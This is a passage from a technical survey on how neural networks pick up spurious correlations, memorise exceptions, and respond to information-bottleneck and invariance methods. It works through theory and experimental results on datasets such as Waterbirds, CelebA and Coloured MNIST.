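The weights also converge to the same direction with or without reweighting. For a confidently correct prediction with margin m, the logistic loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying it by nine gives e^(−(m − ln 9)), which is the loss of an example whose margin is smaller by about 2.2. As training continues, the margins of separable data grow without limit, so this fixed difference becomes negligible relative to them.

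Discarding majority examples changes how many examples the model has to memorise. For example, one could keep all 300 minority points in the synthetic data and only 300 majority points.

| Rule | To memorise among all 3,000 points | To memorise among the 600 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious measurements | 300 | 300 |
| Core measurements | about 476 | about 95 |

Cutting every group to the size of the smallest reduces how much a model must memorise when it uses the core rule. Sagawa and colleagues did this on CelebA, which left 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. The method requires group labels for the training set.

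### What example-specific noise changes

In these experiments, the core feature was noisy enough that a model relying on it would also have had to memorise examples. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can end up relying on the shortcut even when the core feature predicts every label.

Each input has three parts: a core feature that depends only on the label y, a spurious feature that depends on an attribute a, and d coordinates of random noise that differ from example to example. A factor γ multiplies the spurious feature, which makes it faster to learn. In the paper's illustration, γ is 5, and a matches y in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples.

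Without the noise coordinates, the model first learned the spurious feature and fitted the majority. The minority examples still had a high loss, which moved the decision boundary towards the core feature, and the model became accurate on both groups. With the noise coordinates, training began in the same way, but the model used the noise to fit the minority examples, so the boundary never moved towards the core feature.

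Bayat and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model trained by ERM, in the limit of many examples and vanishing weight decay. It requires a to match y in more than 50.1% of training examples. If the noise shrinks to zero, the model relies only on the core feature and labels every new example correctly. If the noise has a standard deviation σ that stays above zero, the model predicts a instead of y on every new example, provided that two further conditions hold:

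- d is much larger than log n, where n is the number of training examples. The noise vectors are then nearly perpendicular.
- γ is much larger than σ√(d/m), where m is the number of majority examples. The spurious feature is then learned faster than anything else.

With 10,000 examples, 9,000 of them in the majority, and 1,000 noise coordinates with σ = 1, log n is 9.2 and σ√(d/m) is 0.33, so a γ of 5 easily satisfies both conditions. Such a model would be correct on half of the test examples and wrong on every example where a and y differ.

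The theorem isolates the effect of memorisation, since both cases have the same spurious correlation and both models reach perfect training accuracy. But a model can reach perfect accuracy from the core feature alone only if that feature is almost free of noise, which is rarely true of photographs or sentences.

### A limit on methods that fit every example

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that in some settings no training objective can find a robust model among the many that fit the data perfectly.

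Wald and colleagues considered a linear classifier and two training environments that share a core direction in the input. Both environments also contain a spurious direction, whose correlation with the label has strength θ₁ = 1 in the first and θ₂ in the second. A robust classifier must work for any strength from −1 to 1. They showed that for some choices of signal strengths, noise level and number of dimensions, all the training data is easy to fit and a particular two-stage method learns a robust classifier. But with the same choices, any classifier that fits every training example with a margin, however it was trained, has an error of at least 50% for some correlation strength in that range. Each of these results holds with a probability of at least 99%.

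A robust classifier that fits all the data exists in this setting, but the data do not contain enough information to find it. In so many dimensions, the training examples provide no useful information about directions outside their span, so the learned classifier is in effect a weighted sum of those examples. Fitting everything in the first environment requires a certain total weight on the examples, and each one adds some of the spurious direction to the classifier.

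The two-stage method avoids the problem by fitting only two numbers in its second stage. It first trains one classifier per environment, using half of that environment's data. It then uses the other half to choose the two weights that combine the classifiers, so that positive examples get the same average score in both environments. If θ₂ is 0.5, the second classifier contains half as much of the spurious direction as the first. Subtracting half of the first classifier from the second cancels the spurious direction and leaves half of the core direction.

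In simulations, five published methods for learning robust models beat ERM in low dimensions, but lost their advantage once they fitted every training example. On Waterbirds, a penalty meant to equalise the rate of missed waterbirds across backgrounds also stopped working at that point. In the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the gap between backgrounds by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

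The theorem covers only linear models, and its conditions restrict θ₂. For instance, with 800 examples in the first environment and 100 in the second, the proof applies if the correlation is weaker or absent in the second environment, but not if it clearly reverses there.

### Nuisances and rare patterns

Memorising can also tie a label to an unrelated feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, trained models on handwritten digits and small photographs, each surrounded by a different border of random noise. They then blacked out the image and showed the models only the border. The models often still recovered the label, but did so less often when they had more training data and were more accurate on test images.

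For models that are linear in a fixed set of features, the researchers derived how much the border alone changes the output:

change = γ × (label − prediction without this example)

Here γ measures how similar the border alone is to the whole image in the model's feature space (it is unrelated to the γ of Bayat and colleagues). If the label is 1 and a model trained without the example predicts 0.2, then a γ of 0.25 means that the border shifts the output by 0.2. γ increases with the share of the input that the border occupies and also depends on the activation function. For a border covering half of the input, two activation functions from the experiments give γ values of 0.25 and 0.004.

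The second factor explains why exceptions affect the trained model most. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and a model that relies on a shortcut is trained without one positive example. The model might predict 0.9 for that example if it follows the shortcut, which leaves an error of 0.1 to memorise, but −0.9 if it breaks the shortcut, which leaves an error of 1.9. The model's average error can be low even when its error on every exception is large.

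A few training examples can even create a spurious link. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a handful of training images from one class, then added it to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose noticeably. When the pattern was strong noise across the whole image, adding it to three of the 50,000 or more training images was enough to increase this count significantly on all three datasets. Accuracy on test images without the pattern barely changed, so an ordinary test would not reveal the link. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to drop further when about 10 to 100 training images had it.

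Yang and colleagues found similar effects with natural scenes. They removed every photograph with a given setting, such as autumn, from a training set with 60 types of object, then added back a few that all showed the same type, such as aeroplanes. In five of nine trials, adding ten photographs, under 0.02% of the set, made the network misclassify significantly more of the other objects in that setting as the chosen type. These were the only training photographs with that setting, so the result does not show that ten could outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

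Larger networks did not always learn the rare links more easily. This need not contradict Sagawa and colleagues, who found their effect of size under two conditions that don't apply here: a shortcut fitted most of the data, and the loss gave minority groups extra weight.

### Which examples networks memorise, and where

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) formally defined an example's memorisation score as the probability that a network labels it correctly after training on it, minus the probability after training on the same data without it. A score near 1 means the network cannot infer the label from the rest of the data. Using an approximation that avoids retraining for each example, Bayat and colleagues found that under ordinary training, the minority groups of Waterbirds had higher scores than the majority groups.

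In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a network that memorise the exceptions. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and zeroed out up to three of its channels (the filters within its layers), choosing those with the largest gradients or weights. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 percentage points in a minority group, compared with at most 2.15 in the majority groups. Test accuracy stayed relatively stable, as expected if the channels held details of particular training images. Influential channels appeared in many of the early layers and in the last few.

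This is weaker evidence of concentrated memorisation than it may seem. The network's training accuracy was only 47.8% for landbirds on water and 69.6% for waterbirds on land, so it had not memorised much of the minority. Predictions in those groups were probably also closer to the decision boundary than in the majority groups, where accuracy exceeded 97%, so almost any disturbance would change more of them.

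The researchers then fine-tuned the network to produce similar representations with and without its most influential channels. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.87 points on Waterbirds and 10.77 on CelebA. However, the procedure added loss terms and implicitly gave more weight to difficult examples, which may account for part of the gain.

An experiment in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) supports the finding about earlier layers. To estimate memorisation scores with less compute, Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all the data and then retrained only its last layer without certain examples. This method completely failed to detect the memorised examples, so most of the memorising must already have happened in the representation.

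### Turning memorisation into a training signal

A network's prediction for an example it has not trained on cannot come from memorising that example, so it better reflects the rule the network has learned. Bayat and colleagues use such predictions in a method called memorisation-aware training (MAT). They split the data randomly in half, train an auxiliary network on each half while encouraging it to rely on shortcuts, and record its predictions for the other half. They then calibrate these predicted probabilities and add the logarithms to the main network's outputs during training.

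In the factory, the auxiliary networks might give "defective" a probability of 95% for any photograph in yellow light. This prediction is added to the main network's output during training, so the main network gains nothing by learning the lamp rule, because the gradients for that rule from the ordinary photographs and the exceptions cancel out. It can still lower its loss by detecting cracks. For a sound bracket in yellow light, its own output has to favour "sound" by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 in log-odds, to bring the combined probability to 50%. After training, the main network predicts without the added term.

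The table shows their results in per cent. Except in the last column, the researchers used group labels in the validation set to choose the final model. Neither method used group labels for training.

| Test set | ERM: average | ERM: worst group | MAT: average | MAT: worst group | MAT: worst group, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 72.6 | 90.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 95.6 | 47.2 | 92.4 | 90.5 | 89.9 |
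| MultiNLI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 79.4 | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 83.1 | 69.5 | 84.3 | 74.0 | 68.1 |

MAT also lowered the memorisation scores on Waterbirds and made them similar across groups. The gains are largest on the two image datasets, which fits the theory, since scarce groups are a bigger problem in MultiNLI and CivilComments than a strong shortcut. Two earlier methods did better than MAT on Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy slightly above 90%. MAT's loss also does not prevent memorising, and a large enough network could still fit the exceptions one by one. It therefore matters that the researchers stopped training once worst-group validation accuracy no longer improved.

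Two papers from 2026 use signs of memorisation to find the exceptions. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) estimate an example's memorisation score from its average loss during training, which takes little compute. A single score of this kind mostly reflects the shortcut, so an ordinary bird on an unusual background looks difficult and an unusual bird on a typical background looks easy. They therefore train one network that exaggerates the shortcut and a second that must improve on the first one's predictions, and compute a separate score from each. Their method first selects examples that are difficult for the shortcut, then fills the remaining places according to how difficult the core feature is.

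Ordinary training on the chosen 10% of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.91%, up from 81.15% with the full dataset, while average accuracy fell from 97.97% to 92.83%. The method used no group labels. The chosen 10% is about 480 photographs, twice the number of minority examples, so an ideal selection would be half minority and half majority. A random selection balanced with true group labels did slightly better, at 92.67%, which suggests that most of the gain on this dataset comes from balance. On a coloured-digit dataset in which 99.5% of examples follow the shortcut, the two-score method reached 83.37%, compared with 71.68% for the balanced random selection, although the results for the random selection varied widely between runs.

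Many methods look for exceptions early in training, before the network has memorised them. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) instead looks for them in a fully trained network, on the grounds that memorised examples depend on weights tailored to each one. Using the identified exceptions to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when true group labels were available.

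### When memorising rare examples helps

Feldman argued that memorisation can be necessary for high accuracy, which is a serious objection to suppressing it. Many datasets have a long tail of rare subpopulations, such as an uncommon bird seen from an odd angle, and a training set of n examples will contain just one example of many of them. Memorising that example's label will probably help with a future example if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, but is useless if the subpopulation is much rarer. One example is not enough to determine which is true, so the best policy is to memorise the label in both cases.

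Feldman calculated how much a learner's error increases if it doesn't memorise exceptions, using 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error, which is about 15% for ten balanced classes.

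Feldman and Zhang tested the argument by training 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet. About 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. They also found 1,462 test images (2.92% of the test set) whose accuracy depended strongly on at least one memorised training image, and 1,298 of these depended on exactly one. In most of these pairs, the training and test images looked alike. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features.

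Part of the disagreement comes from how memorisation is defined. Feldman's score counts any fit that depends on having seen the example, even if what the network learned carries over to similar examples. The score is high, for instance, when a network learns what a rare bird looks like from a single photograph. In Bayat and colleagues' model, the noise in each example is unrelated to the noise in every other, so fitting it can never help with new data.

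The two arguments also assume different alternatives to memorising. In Feldman's model, no rule learned from the other data predicts the label of the rare example, and test data come from the same distribution as the training data. By contrast, a core feature would correctly label most exceptions to a shortcut. Memorising these exceptions does harm because it removes the loss that would have led the network to learn that feature. The harm is small while exceptions are rare, but becomes large after a shift that makes them common, such as the change of lamps in the factory.

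Label noise complicates both arguments. On Feldman's account, a model should not memorise a mislabelled example from a common subpopulation, since the other examples reveal the correct label. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, adds that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets.

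But removing example-specific detail does not solve the problem if the model must still fit every noisy label. Bayat and colleagues showed this by fitting a curve to data with noisy labels. With a small amount of example-specific noise in the inputs, the model learned the true curve and used the input noise to fit the label errors, so its predictions for new inputs stayed accurate. With ten times as much input noise, it relied on that noise and learned the curve only partly. With none, it learned a distorted curve that passed through every wrong label, and it did badly on new data.

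Compression and regularisation can both limit memorising. Feldman's analysis implies that a model that can no longer memorise loses accuracy on examples whose labels it cannot infer from the rest of the data, and that the loss is greatest for the rarest subgroups.

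## What an information bottleneck removes and what it leaves

The most direct way to compress a representation is to charge for every bit it holds about the input. Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed an objective of this kind, the information bottleneck, in 1999. Training searches for an encoder, from input X to representation Z, that minimises

H(Y|Z) + β × I(Z;X)

The first term is the number of bits of uncertainty about the label Y that remain once Z is known. The second is the number of bits Z holds about the input, multiplied by a weight β. If β is 0.1, storing another bit about the input lowers the total only if it removes more than 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the label.

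A representation is sufficient if it keeps everything the input reveals about the label, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient representation contains less information about the input. As β approaches zero, the solution approaches a minimal sufficient representation. A larger β can also discard information about the label.

### Why nuisances disappear

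Achille and Soatto (2017) proved in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* that this kind of compression removes nuisances. Let N be a nuisance and Z a sufficient representation. The proof has four steps.

1. Z depends on the label and the nuisance only through the input, and processing an input cannot add information. Therefore I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X).
2. The information that Z holds about the pair splits into two parts, I(Z;Y,N) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N). Therefore I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y|N).
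3. Because N is independent of Y, H(Y|N) = H(Y), and so I(Z;Y|N) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,N). Learning N in addition to Z cannot increase the uncertainty about Y, so this is at least H(Y) − H(Y|Z), which is I(Z;Y).
4. Because Z is sufficient, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Substituting this gives the bound:

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y)

The right-hand side is the number of bits that Z holds beyond those needed for the label. Suppose that in the second bracket factory, where a coin toss chose the lamp, cracks fully determine the label and the label has 0.87 bits of uncertainty, as in the first factory. A representation that stores both crack and lamp holds 1.87 bits, so it can hold at most one bit about any nuisance, which is exactly what it holds about the lamp. A representation that stores only the crack holds 0.87 bits, so the bound is zero for every nuisance, including ones the engineers never thought of.

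Achille and Soatto also showed that the bound is nearly tight, because some nuisance always comes within H(Y|X) of it. When the input determines the label, H(Y|X) is zero, so a sufficient representation is free of all nuisances if and only if it is minimal. To illustrate the effect, they trained a network to predict 40 attributes of the portraits in CelebA, then reconstructed the portraits from its representation. Stronger compression made the backgrounds more random but left the facial features recognisable.

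The third step fails for a spurious feature. In the first factory, knowing the lamp reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.87 bits to 0.29, so H(Y|N) does not equal H(Y). A representation that stores only the crack is still minimal and sufficient there. The formula would bound its information about the lamp at zero, but the representation contains 0.58 bits.

Achille and Soatto reject as too weak a looser definition that might rescue the result, in which a nuisance is anything that adds no information about the label once the input is known. If the photograph determines the label, nothing else adds information about the label, so even the crack would count as a nuisance.

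They do describe invariance to nuisances as protection against spurious correlations in the training set. This holds for correlations that arise by chance, when a nuisance correlates with the label in a small sample. It does not hold for the yellow lamp, because more photographs from the same factory would only confirm the lamp's link to defects.

### Coloured digits with noisy labels

Coloured MNIST shows how the objective treats a spurious feature, in this case colour. Shape (whether the digit is below 5) matches the noisy label in 75% of images, and colour matches it in 85% across the two training environments combined. Shape therefore carries 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits of information about the label, and colour carries 1 − 0.610 = 0.390 bits.

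Shape and colour together carry less information about the label than the sum of what each carries alone, because their information partly overlaps. They agree in 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 67.5% of images, which gives the pair an entropy of 1.910 bits. Once the label is known, 0.811 bits of uncertainty remain about shape and 0.610 about colour. Subtracting both from the pair's entropy leaves 0.489 bits of information about the label. The table compares four noiseless encoders, and its last three columns give the value of the objective, where lower is better.

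| Z keeps | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y) | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shape | 1 | 0.189 | 0.861 | 1.011 | 1.311 |
| Colour | 1 | 0.390 | 0.660 | 0.810 | 1.110 |
| Both | 1.910 | 0.489 | 0.607 | 0.893 | 1.466 |

Encoding shape as well as colour takes another 0.910 bits and removes 0.098 bits of uncertainty about the label, so it improves the objective only when β is below 0.098 / 0.910, or about 0.11. Above that value, the best of these encoders keeps colour alone. Its predictions are right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test environment, where the link between colour and label reverses. No value of β makes shape alone the best choice, because shape takes as many bits to encode as colour and is less informative about the label.

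Above a β of 0.39, keeping nothing is the best of the four. Encoders that add noise can still do slightly better beyond that point, but *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) proves that no encoder beats keeping nothing once β reaches 1. A representation cannot hold more bits about the label than about the input, so when β is at least 1, the penalty for input information is at least as large as the gain from label information. Noise also helps at lower β, and at β = 0.2 it can reduce the objective from 0.810 to about 0.803. It does this mainly by blurring the code for images in which shape and colour disagree, but the code still follows colour more often than not.

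A low β does not prevent the collapse either. When shape and colour disagree, colour is right 65% of the time in training, so the best classifier follows colour even if the representation contains both. If it does contain both, someone could later retrain the last layer to use shape. Deng and Jia (2022) trained networks on this kind of data in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. The networks scored 9.94% in the test environment both with and without a bottleneck, almost exactly the predicted 10%.

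The example also shows a limit of the result about nuisances. Shape and colour agree in 67.5% of images with either label, so whether they agree is independent of the label and is by definition a nuisance. But a minimal sufficient representation has to keep both features, so it retains all 0.910 bits of this nuisance. The bound allows this because noisy labels leave H(Y|X) well above zero.

### Coloured digits with clean labels

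Now suppose that no labels are flipped and colour matches them 90% of the time. Shape carries 1 bit about the label, and colour carries 0.531 bits. The objective is β if the code keeps only shape, 0.469 + β if it keeps only colour, and 1.469β if it keeps both. Keeping only shape gives the lowest objective for every β between 0 and 1, and a code limited to one bit would also keep shape.

*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) gives a general form of this argument. If F is an informative feature and R is a redundant one, meaning that R adds nothing about the label once F is known, then F and R together carry the same information about the label as F alone, but at least as much about the input. Dropping R can therefore save bits without losing information about the label. A spurious feature can be redundant even when it is strongly correlated with the label, so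 compression can remove it in a way that Achille and Soatto's bound does not cover.

Label noise by itself does not change which feature survives. Suppose the experimenters again flip 25% of the labels, but first assign colours that match the unflipped labels in 85% of images. Colour then matches the final label in only 67.5% of images and carries 0.090 bits of information about it, while shape still carries 0.189. Colour adds no information about the label once shape is known, and the best one-bit code keeps shape. In the original dataset, the colours are based on the flipped labels, so they contain information about the flips that the shapes do not.

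### Features that are hard to compute

In both calculations, shape and colour take one bit each, although a network can read colour from a single pixel and needs several layers to recognise a digit. Mutual information depends only on which inputs Z distinguishes, not on the computation needed to do so. If someone replaced the digit's shape with an encrypted message that determined the label, the code would keep the decrypted message and still use only one bit.

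*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and proposes an alternative measure of what a computationally limited observer can learn. Rules that take more data to learn already have a greater description length.

Gradient training is sensitive to how hard a feature is to compute. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network whose core feature is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, which equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither input predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them, but it can read the spurious feature directly. During training, the spurious feature eventually suppresses the core one. The main theorem shows that the spurious feature inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The bottleneck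 objective would score the two features equally in that case, since each would give the whole label in one bit.

Both the bottleneck objective and gradient descent affect which features a network learns. With clean labels, the objective favours shape, but the network may come to rely on colour before it has learned to recognise digits. The calculations describe the best possible encoder, so they can overstate how well a trained one will do.

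### Adding a requirement of invariance

The noisy-label calculation pooled the two training environments and so discarded the difference in how reliable colour is in each. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced along with the dataset, uses this difference. It searches for representations on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment, and chooses the one with the lowest average loss. A classifier based on colour should assign its prediction a probability of 80% in the first environment and 90% in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is optimal in both. A classifier based on shape should assign 75% in each, which satisfies the requirement.

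*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) examines why IRM did well on the original Coloured MNIST but no better than ERM on a version with clean labels. It attributes the difference to whether the core features are fully informative, meaning that the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once they are known. Shape is fully informative in the clean version but only partly so in the original.

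They illustrate the fully informative case with two binary features. The core feature x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and equals the label, and the spurious feature x₂ matches it with a probability p above 50%. A linear classifier predicts 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > (w₁ + w₂) / 2

Every classifier with w₁ larger than the absolute value of w₂ labels all four combinations correctly. Suppose w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.8 and the threshold is 0.9. This rule makes no mistakes in any training environment, so IRM does not rule it out, even if more environments of the same kind are added. But if x₂ takes a new value in the test data, such as −2, the weighted sum for an example with label 1 is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which is below the threshold, and the prediction is wrong. Only a rule with w₂ = 0 is correct for every value of x₂.

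A bottleneck selects the rule that ignores the spurious feature x₂, because it has the lowest entropy of the rules that make no errors. With p = 90%, a classifier that uses both features produces four scores, with an entropy of 1.469 bits. Setting w₂ = 0 reduces this to two scores, with an entropy of 1 bit. A classifier that used only x₂ would also have an entropy of 1 bit, but it would make errors.

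In the partly informative case, the bottleneck can do harm, as in the original Coloured MNIST. Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which the label is the XOR of two core features plus noise, and a spurious feature matches the label more reliably than the core features predict it. Minimising entropy then favours the spurious feature, and the invariance requirement excludes it. Because it is rarely clear which case applies, they recommend combining the bottleneck with the invariance requirement. Their method, IB-IRM, picks the representation with the lowest entropy among those that satisfy the IRM condition and predict well enough. IB-ERM is the same method without the invariance condition.

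The guarantees also depend on support overlap, meaning that every feature value in the test data also occurred in training, though perhaps with a different frequency. The table covers linear classification and follows the summary of theoretical results in the conference paper by Ahuja and colleagues. "Yes" means that the method is guaranteed to reach the lowest possible worst-case error across environments.

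| Core features | Overlap: core | Overlap: spurious | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | No | Yes or no | No | No | No | No |
| Fully informative | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Partly informative | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fully informative | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partly informative | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

No algorithm can guarantee success in the first row. If every bracket in the training photographs has either no crack or one longer than 5 mm, any cut-off between 0 and 5 mm fits the data, so the data can't determine how to classify a 2 mm crack. In the second row, the bottleneck determines whether the algorithm succeeds.

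A later version of the paper tightened the conference paper's condition for ERM and IRM in the fourth row, requiring overlap for combinations of core and spurious features rather than for each separately. The difference matters in a factory where yellow light and cracks always go together, because training would include both cracked brackets and white light but never a cracked bracket under white light.

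Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labelled by people are fully informative, because the labellers look at the object and ignore the background. That is plausible for birds and digits but less so in medicine, where an X-ray can leave doubt about the diagnosis. Knowing which hospital system supplied the image then helps predict the diagnosis, because pneumonia is much more common in some systems' X-rays than in others'.

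The theory also covers training speed. In the two-feature example, gradient descent without a bottleneck eventually finds the right rule, but very slowly. With p = 90% and a particular penalty strength, the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight falls below 0.001 with the bottleneck, but is still at least 0.09 after the same time without the bottleneck. The practical method replaces entropy, which is difficult to optimise, with the variance of the model's output. A bell curve has the highest entropy for a given variance, so reducing the variance lowers an upper limit on the entropy.

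### When the shortcut takes fewer bits

The guarantee for fully informative core features assumes that the spurious features are a linear function of the core features plus independent noise. Deng and Jia constructed cases where the two kinds of features are related differently and IB-IRM fails.

In one example, the core feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and its sign determines the label. The spurious feature is −1 or 1 in one training environment and −0.5 or 0.5 in the other, and its sign always matches the label. The core feature has an entropy of 2.58 bits, and the spurious feature has 1 bit. A classifier based on the spurious feature makes no training errors, is optimal in both environments and has the lowest entropy, so it is a solution of IB-IRM. In the test environment, the relationship between the spurious feature's sign and the label reverses, so the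 classifier gets every prediction wrong.

In their other case, the spurious feature is always −2 in the first environment and always 2 in the second, so it has no entropy within either. The core feature is the spurious feature plus or minus 1, so each of these environments contains only one label, apart from noise. In the test environment, the spurious feature is always 1 while the core feature is −1 or 3, and a classifier based on the spurious feature is right half the time. A training environment with a single label is artificial, so the first case is more worrying.

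Deng and Jia generalise the first case by proving that ERM, IRM and both bottleneck methods fail when a linear boundary in the spurious features perfectly separates the labels across all training environments, and those features have lower entropy than the core features in each environment. They argue that perfect separation is common in images, because points in high-dimensional space are easy to separate. In *BoRAD*, Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) similarly argue that bottlenecks in general preserve a shortcut if the shortcut is the most compact sufficient summary of the training data.

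The preference for the spurious feature in these examples depends partly on where one measures entropy. A nonlinear encoder could reduce the six core values to their sign, which takes 1 bit, and the two features would then tie. Where one measures entropy also matters in Ahuja and colleagues' two-feature example. Once the classifier has turned its scores into predictions, the rules with w₂ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0 have identical one-bit outputs on the training data, so an information measure computed from those outputs cannot separate them. The bottleneck and the linear form of the score together select the right rule.

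Deng and Jia's remedy, the counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB), gets the missing information from a person. It trains a linear model with a bottleneck and splits the input into the part the model uses and the part it ignores. It then makes two versions of one example, setting the used part to opposite extremes and keeping the ignored part the same. A person labels both versions. If the labels differ, the model has found a core feature. If they are the same, the used part is spurious, so the method deletes it and starts again with the rest of the input. In the factory, this would mean showing an inspector the same bracket under strongly yellow light and then under strongly white light.

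They proved that this works in their linear setting, even with data from a single environment. The proof replaces support overlap with the weaker condition that any linear rule that is best for the core features in training must also be best for them in the test environment. The table shows average test error on three synthetic datasets with one training environment. The margin is the distance between the classes, and gradient training tends to favour features with a large margin.

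| Lower entropy | Larger margin | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Spurious | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Spurious | About equal | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Spurious | Core | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

In the first dataset, the bottleneck more than halved the error of ordinary training. In the third, it raised the error from 0.16 to 0.50, because ordinary training already favoured the core feature and the entropy penalty pushed the model towards the spurious one. CSIB did at least as well as the other methods in all three, but its results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in the third. On Coloured MNIST, CSIB scored 60.0%, compared with 43.8% for IB-IRM and 20.4% for IRM. CSIB depends on examples that a person can still recognise after the extreme changes, which are harder to get with photographs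 than with a few synthetic features.

Maximal coding rate reduction, a related objective, has the same weakness. It compresses representations in the geometric sense, by making each class compact and the classes as different as possible. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied it in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, using a core feature that always equals the label and a spurious feature that sometimes differs from it. If the spurious feature never differs from the label in training, a representation based on it alone achieves the best possible score on the objective, but gets every example wrong when the correlation reverses.

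Zhou and colleagues also showed that covering all combinations in training does not solve the problem. Suppose the spurious feature differs from the label in 0.1% of training examples and 99.9% of test examples. With their precision parameter ε² set to 0.5, a representation based on the spurious feature scores within 1% of the optimum but has a test error of 99.9%. The core feature scores slightly higher, so a perfect optimiser would choose it, but such a small difference provides only a weak training signal for switching to it. The failure remained when they required the same coding scheme to be optimal in every training environment, a constraint similar to IRM.

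### Changing what the bottleneck measures

Some variants replace one of the two information terms. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) adds a penalty on H(Z|Y), the variation left in the representation among examples with the same label, and proves that this penalty isolates the core features if they vary less within a class than the spurious features and are independent of them given the label.

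The first condition fails in the original Coloured MNIST. Given the label, shape has 0.811 bits of uncertainty and colour has 0.610, so the penalty favours colour. The method scored 17.5% on this dataset, but ERM, IRM and the two bottleneck methods scored no higher than 18.4%. On a ten-digit version with clean labels, it scored 85.7%, compared with 71.8% for IB-IRM and 60.3% for ERM. IB-IRM's 18.4% on the original dataset is far below the 43.8% that Deng and Jia measured, so its results on this dataset depend heavily on the details of the experiment.

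Other variants use causal knowledge. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) illustrates a limitation of the ordinary bottleneck with a drug trial in which healthier patients choose to take the drug. A compressed representation will keep information about the patients' health because it predicts the outcome, even though it reveals nothing about the drug's effect. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) changes the objective to reward only the information Z would give about Y if someone intervened to set Z. Repainting a digit does not change its label, so this objective would not reward keeping colour. Estimating this quantity from observational data requires enough knowledge of the causal structure to rule out other explanations for the correlation between Z and Y.

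*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) instead restricts the representation to the target's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Once these variables are known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the target. The restriction protects against changes in variables outside the blanket, but it would not remove colour from the original Coloured MNIST. The experimenters choose the colour according to the label, so colour is a direct effect of the label and belongs to the blanket.

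## How bottleneck-trained models perform under shift

The calculations for Coloured MNIST assumed an ideal encoder and a few features with known probabilities. Nobody can compute I(X;Z) exactly for a network that turns photographs into vectors of 2,048 numbers, so researchers minimise an upper bound on it. The resulting models make fewer mistakes on corrupted images. But their advantage is small on new domains, and it varies by dataset when the training data contains misleading correlations.

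### Training with noise and a penalty

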